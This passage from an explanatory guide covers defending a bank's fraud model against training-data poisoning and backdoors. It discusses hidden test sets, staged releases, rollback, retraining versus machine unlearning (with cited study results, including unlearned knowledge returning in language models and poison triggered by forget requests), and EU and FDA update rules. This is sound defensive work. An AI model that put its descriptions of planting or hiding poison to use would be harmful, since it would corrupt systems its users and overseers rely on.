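After training, the bank tests the candidate on payments that its builders have never seen. Someone outside the maintenance team keeps this test set, runs the test and reports only whether the candidate passed. Detailed results would help the data scientist more, but each round of them would also make it easier to fit the next candidate to the test. ETSI recommends using independent security testers with skills relevant to the system.

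A pass mark based on average accuracy will miss an error aimed at one shop. Testers can look for such errors by running the candidate and the live model on the same 20,000 payments and examining every decision that changed. If the two models disagree about 200 payments, investigators can read them all in two days. They might notice that the candidate accepts nearly every payment at a shop where the live model blocks a third of them. The testers need only the decisions, and the software should withhold the exact scores because comparing them across versions can reveal information about the training data.

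Neither test will find a backdoor unless the trigger happens to be in the test payments.

### Releasing to a few customers first

The bank can first run the candidate alongside the live model without acting on its answers, then let it decide a small share of real payments. A 10% share would be about 67 payments a day. If the live model blocks 1% of payments and a fault makes the candidate block 5%, the candidate will block about ten payments in three days, when the live model would have blocked about two. Staff would notice the problem quickly, and nine out of ten customers would be unaffected.

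A small release is much worse at revealing missed fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, the candidate would process about ten fraudulent payments in a month. A sound model that catches 80% of fraud would catch six or fewer of those ten about 12% of the time, so one bad month would be weak evidence of a fault. The true labels also arrive late, and an attacker with a backdoor can wait for the full release before using it.

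A bank that buys its model from a supplier depends on the supplier for this stage. ETSI recommends that developers give their customers preview access and let them choose between numbered versions. If the supplier replaces the model without warning, the bank's earlier test results apply to a model it no longer uses.

### Going back to the last good version

If the July model performs badly, the quickest remedy is to restore the June model. That takes minutes if the bank has kept everything the old model needs. The saved parameters are useless if the payment system no longer calculates one of the old model's features, so the bank should practise the switch before an emergency.

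Knowing which version was good is harder. If a contractor began falsifying labels in February and the bank finds out in July, every version since February, including June's, was trained on false labels. The bank would have to return to January's model, which was trained before the newer fraud methods appeared and may have used customer records the bank has since erased. The bank can run an old version while it repairs the current one, but the older the version, the sooner it must be replaced.

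### Repairing the model by retraining or unlearning

The bank can repair the model by deleting the poisoned records and retraining on the clean dataset. If training takes weeks, unlearning looks more attractive because it adjusts the existing parameters with a fraction of the computation. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the original training computation.

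None of the eight methods matched retraining across the attacks. The table shows some results for an attack that lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's overall accuracy by altering 1,250 of its 50,000 training images.

| Treatment | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poisoned pictures | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, an unlearning method | 84.2% |
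| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |

Further training on clean data worked well here, but it typically failed when the attacker had targeted particular pictures. This failure is worse because the model's accuracy looks normal while the planted error remains. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why the repair fails. Poisoned records move the parameters further than ordinary records do, so a short repair doesn't move them all the way back. Poisoned records also move the parameters in a direction that clean records hardly affect, so more clean training doesn't reverse the change. The researchers tested these explanations only on simple models.

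The researchers also found that most of the unlearning methods scored well on a standard membership inference test, but a more sensitive test showed that they had failed. For this test, the researchers had added faint random noise to some training pictures and kept a copy of the noise. After unlearning, they could still detect its influence on the model.

Later work has produced better methods without overturning the result. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method, Reload, generally corrected poisoned models better than competing methods did, although a method that needed far more computation did better on one image dataset. In *MUBox* (2025), success varied greatly with the type of poisoning. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) warns that a method can remove a backdoor and still leave other influence of the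 same records, so a backdoor test alone is weak evidence of success.

Monthly retraining may also undo unlearning. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) found that harmless later training brought removed knowledge back in most of the language models it tested. That experiment concerned facts, and poison may behave differently, but a bank that unlearned something in July would have to test for it again in August. Attackers can exploit unlearning too. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes poison that stays inactive until the model's owner carries out a request to forget certain clean records.

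Retraining removes only the poison that someone has found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested models with 1% of their training data manipulated, and retraining failed to remove the harm even when the owner had identified and deleted 80% of the manipulated records. One unlearning method, SSD, removed a simple backdoor when the owner knew only 10% of the manipulated records. SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to the known records, and all the records with one trigger probably rely on the same parameters. But SSD was also among the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues found inadequate, so its success evidently depends on the kind of poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version of SSD that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

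For the fraud model, retraining is the sensible choice. A full run takes six hours, so even a perfect unlearning method that took a tenth of the time would save less than six hours. The bank can remove poisoned labels it hasn't found by deleting more labels than it can prove false. If the dishonest contractor supplied 300 labels a month for five months, the bank can use the signed records to identify all 1,500, discard them, and have other people check those payments again. Only 100 of the labels may have been false, but the bank doesn't need to work out which ones.

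Partitioned training would not reduce the computation needed for this repair, because 1,500 records scattered over 100 submodels would affect nearly all of them. The bank could instead group records by who labelled them, so that one contractor's labels reached only a few submodels. Wang and Feizi mention a related design that divides records by when the owner collected them, which protects against attacks that start too late or don't last long enough. It suits a bank that discovers a month of bad data, but submodels trained on old months could outvote the one trained on the newest fraud.

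### Rules that leave room for routine updates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate the training dataset. As passed in 2024, the Act applied this requirement to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to no later than December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and no later than August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

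The duty may not apply to the imaginary bank, whatever the date. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy, but explicitly excludes detecting financial fraud. A model that decided who could get a loan would be covered, even if the bank retrained it with the same staff and software.

Requiring a full review of every change will discourage owners from updating their models, and an outdated model is also dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration has faced this problem with medical AI. A manufacturer normally needs the agency's permission again before making a significant change to an authorised device. Since the law changed in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks.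 If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

For example, a plan for software that reads X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the new version still finds a stated share of fractures in a separate test set. Extending the software to lung disease would be outside the plan and need a new application. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment.

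A plan like this would also define what the bank counts as a major update. The bank could decide in advance that a routine update uses the same features, the same suppliers and a 12-month window, and must pass the hidden test. Adding a new source of merchant ratings would then be a major update and trigger a full security review. But the reviewers approve the procedure once and never see the later data, so a poisoned batch that passes every test in the plan would count as routine. An attacker who has read the plan would also know which limits to stay within.

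### Urgent fixes

A full check can do more harm by delaying a fix than the fault it might find would do. If criminals discover a weakness that costs customers €50,000 a day, holding back the fix for a 120-day observation period would cost them €6 million. ENISA's *Technical Advisory* (2026), a draft on update mechanisms for software and models, predicts that AI tools that find vulnerabilities will increase the number of fixes manufacturers have to deliver. It calls for secure, timely and reliable delivery of updates.

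Most of the delay comes from only two of the checks, as these estimates for the imaginary bank show.

| Check | Normal time | In an urgent fix |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and hashes | Under a minute | Keep |
| Review of 220 flagged records | Two days | Leave the records out and review them later |
| Retraining | Six hours | Keep, or avoid with a temporary rule |
| Hidden test | Under an hour | Keep |
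| Running alongside the live model | 120 days | Replace with a small release for a few hours |

The bank could therefore release a retrained model in about a day and still run the quick checks. This emergency version should expire after, say, two weeks unless it has passed the remaining checks. Otherwise staff will move on to the next problem and the emergency version will become permanent.

Poisoned data can also do the most damage when a model is retrained in a hurry. To learn a new kind of fraud quickly, the bank would be tempted to fine-tune on only the newest payments, leaving the least clean data to dilute the poison. An attacker could even start a wave of fraud to provoke such an update.

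Often the bank can use a hand-written rule instead of training a model. A rule that sends every ferry payment over €100 to an investigator takes minutes to write, and a colleague can read all of it before it goes live. It will annoy some honest travellers, but the bank can withdraw it just as quickly. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for cases where they can't provide an update, and these plans could reasonably include such rules.
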